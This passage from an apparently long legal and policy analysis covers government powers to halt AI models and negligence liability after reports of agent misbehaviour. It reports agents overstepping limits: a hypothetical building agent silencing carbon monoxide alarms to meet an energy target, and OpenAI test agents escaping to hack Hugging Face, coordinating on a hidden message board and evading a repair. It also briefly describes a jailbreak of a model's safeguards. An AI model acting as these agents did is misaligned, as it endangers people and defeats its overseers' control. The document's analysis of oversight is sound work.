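|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's AI law, article 12 | The responsible state agency | Probably not, as nobody had yet been hurt |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Yes, if the agency judged the harm to be imminent |
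| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | Only after an investigation had found a breach |
| China's 2023 and 2026 measures | Several regulators | Unlikely, as the agent was neither producing illegal content nor imitating a person |

### American laws that require only a report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The laws describe one serious form of goal-directed misbehaviour quite precisely. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

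California's law requires developers to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's act, whose current version takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires them to report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an authority within 24 hours.

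Neither law gives anyone the power to halt the model. Perez adds that neither specifies what the recipient of a report should do with it, or ensures that the recipient has the expertise to understand it. An emergency office might learn within a day that a model was deceiving its developer, and then have to rely on that developer to deal with the problem.

The federal government had no dedicated power either. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to get early access to new models. The order stated that nothing in the section on this scheme authorised mandatory licensing or approval. The government still stopped two models ten days later.

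### How the government stopped two models in June 2026

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to cut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

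The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable. According to Sacks, the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all releases of advanced models.

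Anthropic later tested the claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result is specific enough for other researchers to check. The government has not published any evidence against it.

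The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no government had ever enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

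Using a hosted model may not count as an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Access began to return on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about ways of bypassing safeguards. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online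 after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The government was concerned in this case that people might misuse the model, and no AI agent had misbehaved. But the episode showed that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, even without a law written for the purpose, and it put pressure on Congress to write one. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch advanced models on and off, Congress should set proper standards and a defined process.

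### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is one attempt to give public authorities this power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

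The new bill would cover only the largest companies. An AI system would qualify if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others through a hosted or similar service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

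The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The AI system, or someone else, sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
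- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

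The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The third and fourth incidents do not require harm, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. But it is unclear whether they would cover the building agent, because its provider intended it to save energy and only its method was wrong. The Secretary could argue that an agent that silences an alarm has changed a safety restriction or hidden something from a monitoring mechanism. The provider would reply that Congress meant mechanisms that monitor the AI itself. Congress should clarify in the bill which reading is correct, because misbehaviour in pursuit of an intended goal is one of the main dangers of agents.

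The bill's exception for testing is also awkward because it might cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, links the bill to that break-in. But the draft that Lieu posted is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind. A court could decide that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, but a company could reasonably argue that they did not.

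### Other American proposals

Several other proposals would let the government block or suspend dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Power to halt or block | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a halt after a listed incident | Introduced in July and referred to a House subcommittee |
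| FRONTIER Act | The government could suspend a model's development or deployment | Introduced in July, later revised |
| MONITOR Act | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government could block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |
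| Anthropic's draft | The government could block a model by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Leaked in October, due for revision |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, announced on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the policy site Policy Gradients, the July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. Representative Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place. This matters for a shutdown power because a federal regulator may learn about some dangers through state reporting laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while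 imposing a duty of care on AI companies.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, relies on approval before release. That could keep some dangerous models off the market, but it would not stop an agent that starts to misbehave months later. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so its regulator might discover a problem without waiting for a report, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

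Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require the government to persuade a judge before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Requiring a judge's approval would be the best protection against orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but a dangerous agent could do harm before the court ruled.

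Almost all of these proposals target the most advanced models and catastrophic harms. The poisoning of one tenant would not justify a shutdown under most of them, although in Korea a threat to a single life could justify an emergency shutdown. Even if Congress passed any of them, liability rules and any powers other regulators have would remain the main ways to address smaller harms.

### What could go wrong with a shutdown power

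Critics of a shutdown power worry first that governments will use it on weak evidence. In June the government acted on one report, which Anthropic says showed only what weaker models could also do. Governments often have to decide before they have all the facts, and a mistaken halt may be better than a disaster. But AI companies and governments have no agreed scale for how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to discover, but nobody has an equivalent scale for misbehaving agents.

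The process in June was also poor. The letter took effect at once and gave no details of the government's concern, so Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted it. A company cannot easily fix a problem without being told what it is. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on this by letting the company request reconsideration and appeal, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to give the company reasons, only to explain the decision in a report to Congress.

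A halt can also hurt people who depend on the service. The June order was motivated by cybersecurity concerns, but it took Mythos 5 away from people who were defending computer systems. Rozenshtein notes that the ban on foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses that build their operations on a model the government could switch off.

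Some critics think a shutdown switch would itself be dangerous. A 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner is titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. That claim is exaggerated, but criminals or a hostile state could try to impersonate the authority and shut down a system that hospitals or power companies rely on. Perez accepts that a system that obeys any plausible request is easy to hijack.

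The hardest objection is that a shutdown order may be politically motivated. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step that Rozenshtein considers legally dubious and that the company was still fighting in court in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This does not prove that the order was political, and the Amazon report gave the government a real reason to look into the model. But the government never published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was political.

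Anthropic does not oppose a shutdown power in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier in June that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks according to outside assessments. He also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. So Anthropic and its critics disagree mainly about the conditions for using the power.

### Perez's proposals

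Perez proposes such conditions, along with new duties for companies. An agent depends on a model, the tools it can use, the servers that run it, the chips inside them and a supply of electricity, and a different company may control each of these. Perez would require each company to maintain a way of stopping its part and to use it when an authority gives a valid order. Before releasing an agent, the companies would have to agree on a plan for stopping it together.

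An agency responsible for AI could also give emergency orders to companies that supply computing power, host models or connect agents to their tools. It could order them to interrupt a particular activity if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency could therefore make a cloud company stop running an open-weight model that its developer no longer controls, although this would not help with a copy on someone's own computer.

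Each emergency order would have to meet several requirements:

1. It identifies the activity to be stopped and limits disruption to other users.
2. It gives reasons.
3. It expires after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary.
4. It sets the conditions for restarting and names who may certify that the company has met them.
5. The people and companies it affects can get a prompt review.

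To improve the evidence, Perez would give organisations that use an agent access to the provider's test records. They would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the AI Act requires them to inform the provider first. If a user presented credible evidence of danger, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a company's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, but only voluntarily.

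Perez assumes some attempts to stop an agent will fail. Equipment that an agent controls should therefore have a manual stop that anyone present can use, like the button on an escalator. Hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to provide a minimum service without AI. Agents should also have to wait before taking certain irreversible steps, so that a person has time to cancel a payment or recover a deleted file.

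### Which objections these safeguards meet

Perez's requirements deal best with unfair process. They would have required the government to tell Anthropic in June what the problem was and how to restore access to the models. Anthropic could have sought a prompt review, and the order would have lapsed unless the government justified it again. Access returned after a repair, a government check and a staged release, but no law required any of those steps or set a date for them.

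The requirements also reduce the harm to users. An order limited to the reported technique might have left most customers with access, assuming Anthropic could have blocked that technique separately. Minimum services without AI would protect patients and bank customers during a longer halt, though hospitals and banks would have to pay for staff and equipment they might never use. A business that lost sales because of a mistaken order would still bear the loss, even if it won the review. To prevent impersonation, Perez would require systems to verify, without the agent's involvement, who had sent a stop command and whether that person had the authority to send it.

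Better access to evidence would help authorities make fewer mistakes, but it would not settle how much evidence they need to order a shutdown. The June order might well have failed a test of serious and imminent harm, since nobody had shown that the technique had hurt anyone. The same test could prevent an authority from acting early on a slowly developing danger, such as an agent that silences one alarm every few weeks.

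Perez's safeguards answer the objection about political misuse least well. Written reasons and a prompt review would make a pretext easier to expose, but a government could still choose which company to investigate and do a lot of damage before a court intervened. Requiring a judge's approval within a few days of each order would help without causing the delay built into Anthropic's draft. It would also help to give the power to an agency whose head the president could not easily dismiss.

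An order under Perez's rules could have been quite modest for the building agent. On day 34, the agency could have told the provider to block the agent's access to alarm controls in all 400 buildings for two weeks, while letting it continue to save energy. The order might have allowed the provider to restore access once an independent laboratory confirmed that the agent no longer silenced alarms to meet its target. But the agency would first have had to know about the three reports and decide, before anyone was hurt, that harm was imminent.

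## When do reports of misbehaviour oblige a company to act?

Under all four views, a company's duty to act depends on information, but the views differ on how much information the company needs and what it must then do. Depending on the view, the three reports about the building agent obliged the company to warn customers, repair the agent or halt its use.

### Actual and constructive notice

A company has actual notice of a danger if it knows about it, for example because an employee has read a customer's complaint. It has constructive notice if it doesn't know but a reasonable company in its position would have found out, and the law then treats it as if it had known. If someone at the provider read the report on day 20, the provider had actual notice that the agent had silenced an alarm. If the report sat unopened in a support inbox, the provider probably had constructive notice.

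Silenced alarms that nobody reported are harder to classify. The provider may have had no particular reason to search its records for them before day 20. After the first report, searching was an obvious step, so a court could treat the provider as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have found.

In large companies, there is also the question of whose knowledge counts. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the provider could not normally excuse itself by showing that its support staff never told its engineers. Courts are less consistent about combining what different employees know. If three support workers each handled one report, nobody at the provider knew that there was a pattern. The tenant could still argue that a reasonable company would have had a system for bringing safety reports together.

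### Why similar reports count for more

American judges usually let a jury hear about earlier accidents only if the circumstances were substantially similar, but they apply this test less strictly when the claimant only wants to show that the maker had notice. Similarity matters even more with AI agents.

Suppose three managers complain that the agent misread a meter, sent a report to the wrong address and confused two floors of a building. Each error probably has its own cause. Together they suggest that the agent is unreliable, but they don't help anyone predict what it will do next. With the three silenced alarms, by contrast, the agent did the same thing each time, apparently because the alarm interfered with its energy target. The agent has that target in all 400 buildings, so the conflict is likely to arise again.

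A rough calculation shows how quickly such evidence builds up. Suppose that after the first report the provider sees a 10% chance that the agent tends to silence alarms that get in its way, and a 90% chance that this was a one-off fault. If the agent has the tendency, the chance of two more such reports by day 34 is perhaps 50%. If it doesn't, the chance is perhaps 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the original odds of 1 to 9 by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 500. This gives odds of about 56 to 1, or a 98% chance that the agent has the tendency. Even a provider that started at 1% would end up at 83%. Three unrelated errors, such as confusing two floors, would hardly change the estimate, because an agent that silences alarms is no more likely than any other to make them.

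These figures are invented, but OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face supports the reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. The misbehaviour was therefore concentrated on tasks that the agents had no known legitimate way to complete.

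Training may have made the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some models received rewards in training after using methods that OpenAI had not intended, which can reinforce the behaviour. A tendency learned this way can appear wherever the model runs and can persist after the surrounding systems are repaired. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the system that the agents were misusing, and the agents set up a new message board that same day.

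CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This affects how long a report serves as notice. A company may reasonably treat a report of a security hole as dealt with once it has closed the hole, but a report that an agent breaks limits to reach its goal remains a warning until the company has changed the agent's behaviour.

Reports of similar misbehaviour may look unrelated at first. If the building agent silenced an alarm in one building and listed a working sensor as faulty in another, support staff might file one complaint under alarms and the other under hardware. To see the connection, the provider would have to sort its reports by which limit the agent broke and what goal it was pursuing.

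### Learned Hand's test

Notice matters in negligence because it changes what reasonable care requires. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. A precaution is due if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

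The building agent's provider has two main options. It can suspend the agent in all 400 buildings for the ten days its engineers need to find and fix the fault, which costs $80,000 in lost energy savings ($20 per building per day). Or it can remove the agent's ability to silence alarms, which costs $8,000.

A serious injury costs $5 million. Suppose that an agent with the tendency has a 2% chance of seriously injuring someone during those ten days if the provider takes no precaution. On the earlier estimate, the provider sees a 10% chance that its agent has the tendency after one report, and is almost certain of it after three. The probability of a serious injury is therefore 0.2% after one report and about 2% after three.

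| Reports | Expected loss (*P* × *L*) | Restriction ($8,000) | Suspension ($80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% × $5 million = $10,000 | Due | Not due |
| Three | 2% × $5 million = $100,000 | Due | Due |

The provider should therefore have removed the agent's power to silence alarms after the first report, on day 20. By the third report, on day 34, the danger justified suspending the agent.

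The table considers each precaution separately, but taking one can change whether the other is needed. If the provider had restricted the agent on day 20 and the restriction had worked, the second and third reports should not have arrived. If they arrived anyway, the restriction had failed and the provider should have suspended the agent. A provider that had done nothing by day 34 could still try the restriction first. Suspending the agent as well would then be worth $80,000 only if the restriction left more than 80% of the risk in place.

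The provider can't know how well the restriction works before testing it, and the agents at OpenAI got around a fix almost immediately. Suspending the building agent costs $8,000 a day, so if the test took two days, the provider could reasonably stop the agent during the test and then restart it without access to the alarms.

### What the calculation leaves out

The result depends on numbers that nobody really knows. If the probability after one report were 0.15% instead of 0.2%, the expected loss would be $7,500 and the restriction would no longer be required. The provider also makes the first estimate and has an interest in keeping it low. Jurors seldom see the formula, because judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

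The formula also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. The building owners would lose the $80,000 in energy savings, while the tenants bear the risk of poisoning and may gain nothing from the agent. Many people would think it wrong to expose tenants to that risk to lower someone else's electricity bill, even if the savings exceeded the expected harm.

The loss may be larger than the example assumes. Carbon monoxide can poison a whole family, and the same agent runs in 400 buildings, so one fault could injure people in several of them. But suspending the agent can also cause harm if the ordinary controls work less well.

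The provider also has more than two options. For example, it could telephone the managers or make the agent ask for permission before it touches an alarm. A claimant needs to identify only one precaution that the provider should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. In the tenant's case that would probably be the restriction. A suspension from day 34 would have ended on day 44, four days before the poisoning, so it would have helped only if the engineers had fixed the fault.

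### Ramakrishnan and Herbosch on negligence

Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most academic writing on AI liability has been hostile to negligence. Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of it, arguing that a general, flexible standard suits today's most advanced models better than more specialised rules because the models do many kinds of work and change quickly.

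Negligence also accounts better for benefits to people other than the developer. The building agent's provider earns a fee, but the owners save on energy and everyone else gets slightly cleaner air. If the provider had to pay for every injury regardless of fault, it might withdraw an agent that did more good than harm. Under Hand's test, the lost savings count as part of the burden, whoever would have received them.

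Negligence can also apply to a company that hasn't sold anything, whereas Ramakrishnan lists a developer's internal use of its models among the limits on the scope of product liability. This difference matters for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved agents being tested.

Ramakrishnan would have courts add to negligence law something similar to product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets some claimants rely on the way a product failed instead of proving a specific defect. It would apply when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, or when its behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong. If the agent had silenced the alarm in the tenant's building, the tenant could then reach a jury without further evidence of what the provider had done wrong. The provider could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

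The other change would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Emptying a customer's bank account would probably qualify, since it would be theft if a person did it. The duty would then cover some of the purely financial losses that tort law usually leaves to contract.

Herbosch also thinks that courts can adapt existing law, but argues this by asking which liability rules would bring society the greatest net benefit. On this analysis, AI creates distinctive problems mainly when a system is very complex or when many of its benefits go to outsiders. Herbosch wants the law to reflect how much control the injured person had over the risk. A driver who chooses an autonomous car has some control, while a patient may not know that a hospital is using AI. The building manager resembles the driver, and the tenant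 is closer to the patient.

Reports of misbehaviour can make further incidents foreseeable, which supports Herbosch's view that unpredictable agents do not need special liability rules. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the first silenced alarm, but after three reports another was easy to foresee, even if nobody could explain how the model worked.

Ramakrishnan is less confident than Herbosch about how much tort law can achieve, and thinks it has some weaknesses that no change to the liability rules can fix. The most important of these, in Ramakrishnan's view, is that tort law discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

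### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

The events at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell when a company knew enough to act. This chronology draws on OpenAI's account, Axios, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
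| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to agents using the message board. They decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It later rebuilds the affected system and resumes testing |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and widen their access over the next few days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
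| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

By late May, some employees had actual notice that agents were breaking the limits of the test. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board and did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. Different people dealt with the signs in May, June and July, much as three support workers might each handle one report about the building agent. A court that attributed the May team's knowledge to the company would find that OpenAI knew about the behaviour about six weeks before the attack. Unauthorised internet access by agents with hacking skills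 was an obvious reason to investigate, even though knowing about the behaviour isn't the same as foreseeing an attack on another company.

The precaution would also have caused fairly little disruption, because pausing an internal evaluation delays research but doesn't interrupt service to customers. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, after its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

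OpenAI has come close to admitting that it reacted too late. In its technical report, it concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that the company's shorter summary used "should" instead of "could". The difference would matter a great deal in a negligence case, because "should" comes close to conceding a breach, while "could" means only that a precaution was possible.

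On August 4, after the attack, several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They demanded that it immediately stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The letter was not a court order, but if a similar test later caused harm, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI had actual notice of the danger.

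### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

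California also alleges that the attack was part of a pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

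The opening of the complaint does not break down the 80 cases by cause or date, and both affect how strong they are as evidence. By the reasoning that applies to the building agent, 80 cases of agents breaking similar limits for similar reasons would be powerful evidence that it would happen again. Eighty unrelated faults would be much weaker evidence, as would incidents that OpenAI discovered only after July, unless it should have found them earlier.

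OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. It had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab had identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

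This is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. But a company cannot defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that its competitors were just as careless. Hand made this point in 1932, when he held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them. Anthropic and Meta also made their disclosures after the attack, so the disclosures do little to show what OpenAI should have foreseen in May. But they make it hard for any major developer to call such an incident unforeseeable now.

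California's complaint against OpenAI, however, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. The state wants a court to stop the practices, restore money that people lost and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant it finds responsible. Because the state has not accused OpenAI of negligence, it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed a particular victim a duty of care, as Hugging Face would have to in a negligence claim.

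The court may therefore never decide when negligence law required OpenAI to act on the warning signs. The case also concerns agents being tested, not agents customers are using, so it won't directly settle what a provider owes after release. It may help later claimants mainly through the evidence it brings out. If internal messages show who understood the signs in May and June, Hugging Face or another victim could use them in a negligence claim.

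### Florida's negligence claim

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's effects on users. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide and violence and harmed teenagers' mental health. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

In its negligence count, Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn of its risks. The count for gross negligence, a more serious form of carelessness, depends more on notice. Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions urged by its own scientists and that Altman pushed through the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review. It says they did this despite their awareness of the risk, "or circumstances that should have made them aware". Florida pleads both actual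 and constructive notice so it can rely on the second if it cannot prove the first.

Constructive notice can also lead to penalties. Under Florida's consumer protection statute, a company that "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive commits a wilful violation, which carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

Florida's lawsuit comes closer than California's to the question about the building agent, because it involves negligence and a product in use. But the negligence count has no separate claim that OpenAI failed to act on reports it received after release. The strict liability counts likewise describe ChatGPT as dangerous "when it leaves Defendants' control", although OpenAI runs it on servers it controls. Florida has mostly applied the traditional law on products at the time of sale to a continuing service. A ruling in its favour might therefore do little to clarify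 what OpenAI had to do once it began receiving complaints.

### A late email to Australia

Learning of misbehaviour can also oblige a company to tell others about it. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into parts of a Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. OpenAI notified the government on September 10, 84 days later. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

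The 84 days include two delays that raise different legal questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore had at most constructive notice for the first two months, and a claimant would have to show that a reasonable company would have found the intrusion sooner. It had actual notice for nearly four weeks after that. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

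The second delay is harder to defend. A company that has just learned of an intrusion may not know how serious it is, but the owner of the affected system needs time to check for damage and protect its data. A short first message would have given the owner that time, and a fuller report could have followed once the company knew more. Laws on incident reporting often take this two-step approach.

The message also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read it the next day but took another four days to tell the country's cyber-security agency. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. The building agent's provider could make the same mistake by sending an urgent warning to the address its customers use for invoices.

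The harm seems to have been limited, so a negligence claim would be difficult, however late the notice was. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent accessed personal records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). They differ on whether it wrote files to an internal server, as Albanese says it did.

### Does liability discourage companies from looking?

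OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion by reviewing its records, and a prime minister then publicly criticised the company. It told California about more than 80 incidents, and the state cited that number in its complaint. Other companies might conclude that it is safer not to look for misbehaviour. Ramakrishnan finds this disincentive especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of advanced AI. Sharkey, by contrast, expects the threat of lawsuits to make companies look harder.

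Constructive notice is meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by not investigating. It puts a company that should have known about misbehaviour in the same legal position as one that did know. But the claimant has to prove what a reasonable search would have found. That is difficult if the company kept no records, whereas a company that investigates thoroughly creates the evidence a claimant needs.

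American courts protect companies from part of this risk. A claimant generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been careless. But many courts do not extend this protection to the internal investigation that led to the repair, so a jury may still see a frank report on what went wrong.

Investigating a report can save the company money. Suppose the building agent's provider could reliably search its records for other silenced alarms in an afternoon, for $2,000. Without a search, it should spend $8,000 on the restriction after the first report. If it searches first, there is a 90% chance it will find a one-off fault and can leave the agent as it is. Its expected cost is then $2,000 plus 10% of $8,000, or $2,800. The search also protects the tenants, because if the agent has the tendency, the provider learns this on day 20 instead of day 34.

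A provider has much less incentive to search for misbehaviour before the first report, when it doesn't know what to look for. A broad search costs more, may find nothing and could create new duties if it finds a problem. A legal duty to monitor, like the one in German law, is most useful at this stage because it can put a company at fault for not looking.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine could let the tenant reach a jury based on what the agent did, so the provider would gain less from having no record of what its staff knew. The provider might even want good records to show the jury that it had been careful.

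Neither rule would make companies publish what they find. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for regulation in which public institutions or neutral experts make sure developers investigate and reduce risks properly. Before any accident, an inspector could check whether the building agent's provider kept a log of silenced alarms and whether anyone read it.

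## Can a running AI agent be stopped or recalled?

A log of silenced alarms is useful only if someone can act on it. Negligence law does not require a company to do the impossible, and a regulator's order achieves nothing if the company cannot carry it out. Lawmakers therefore need to know how often people manage to stop AI systems that are causing harm, and what prevents them when they fail. Perez studied this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI.

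### The incident record

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules to the other 1,400. Each model classified every incident from the same reports, without access to the other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements, some case by case and the rest under rules fixed in advance. Removing 187 incidents in which AI had played only an incidental part left 1,213.

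In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. That incident is among the 972, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

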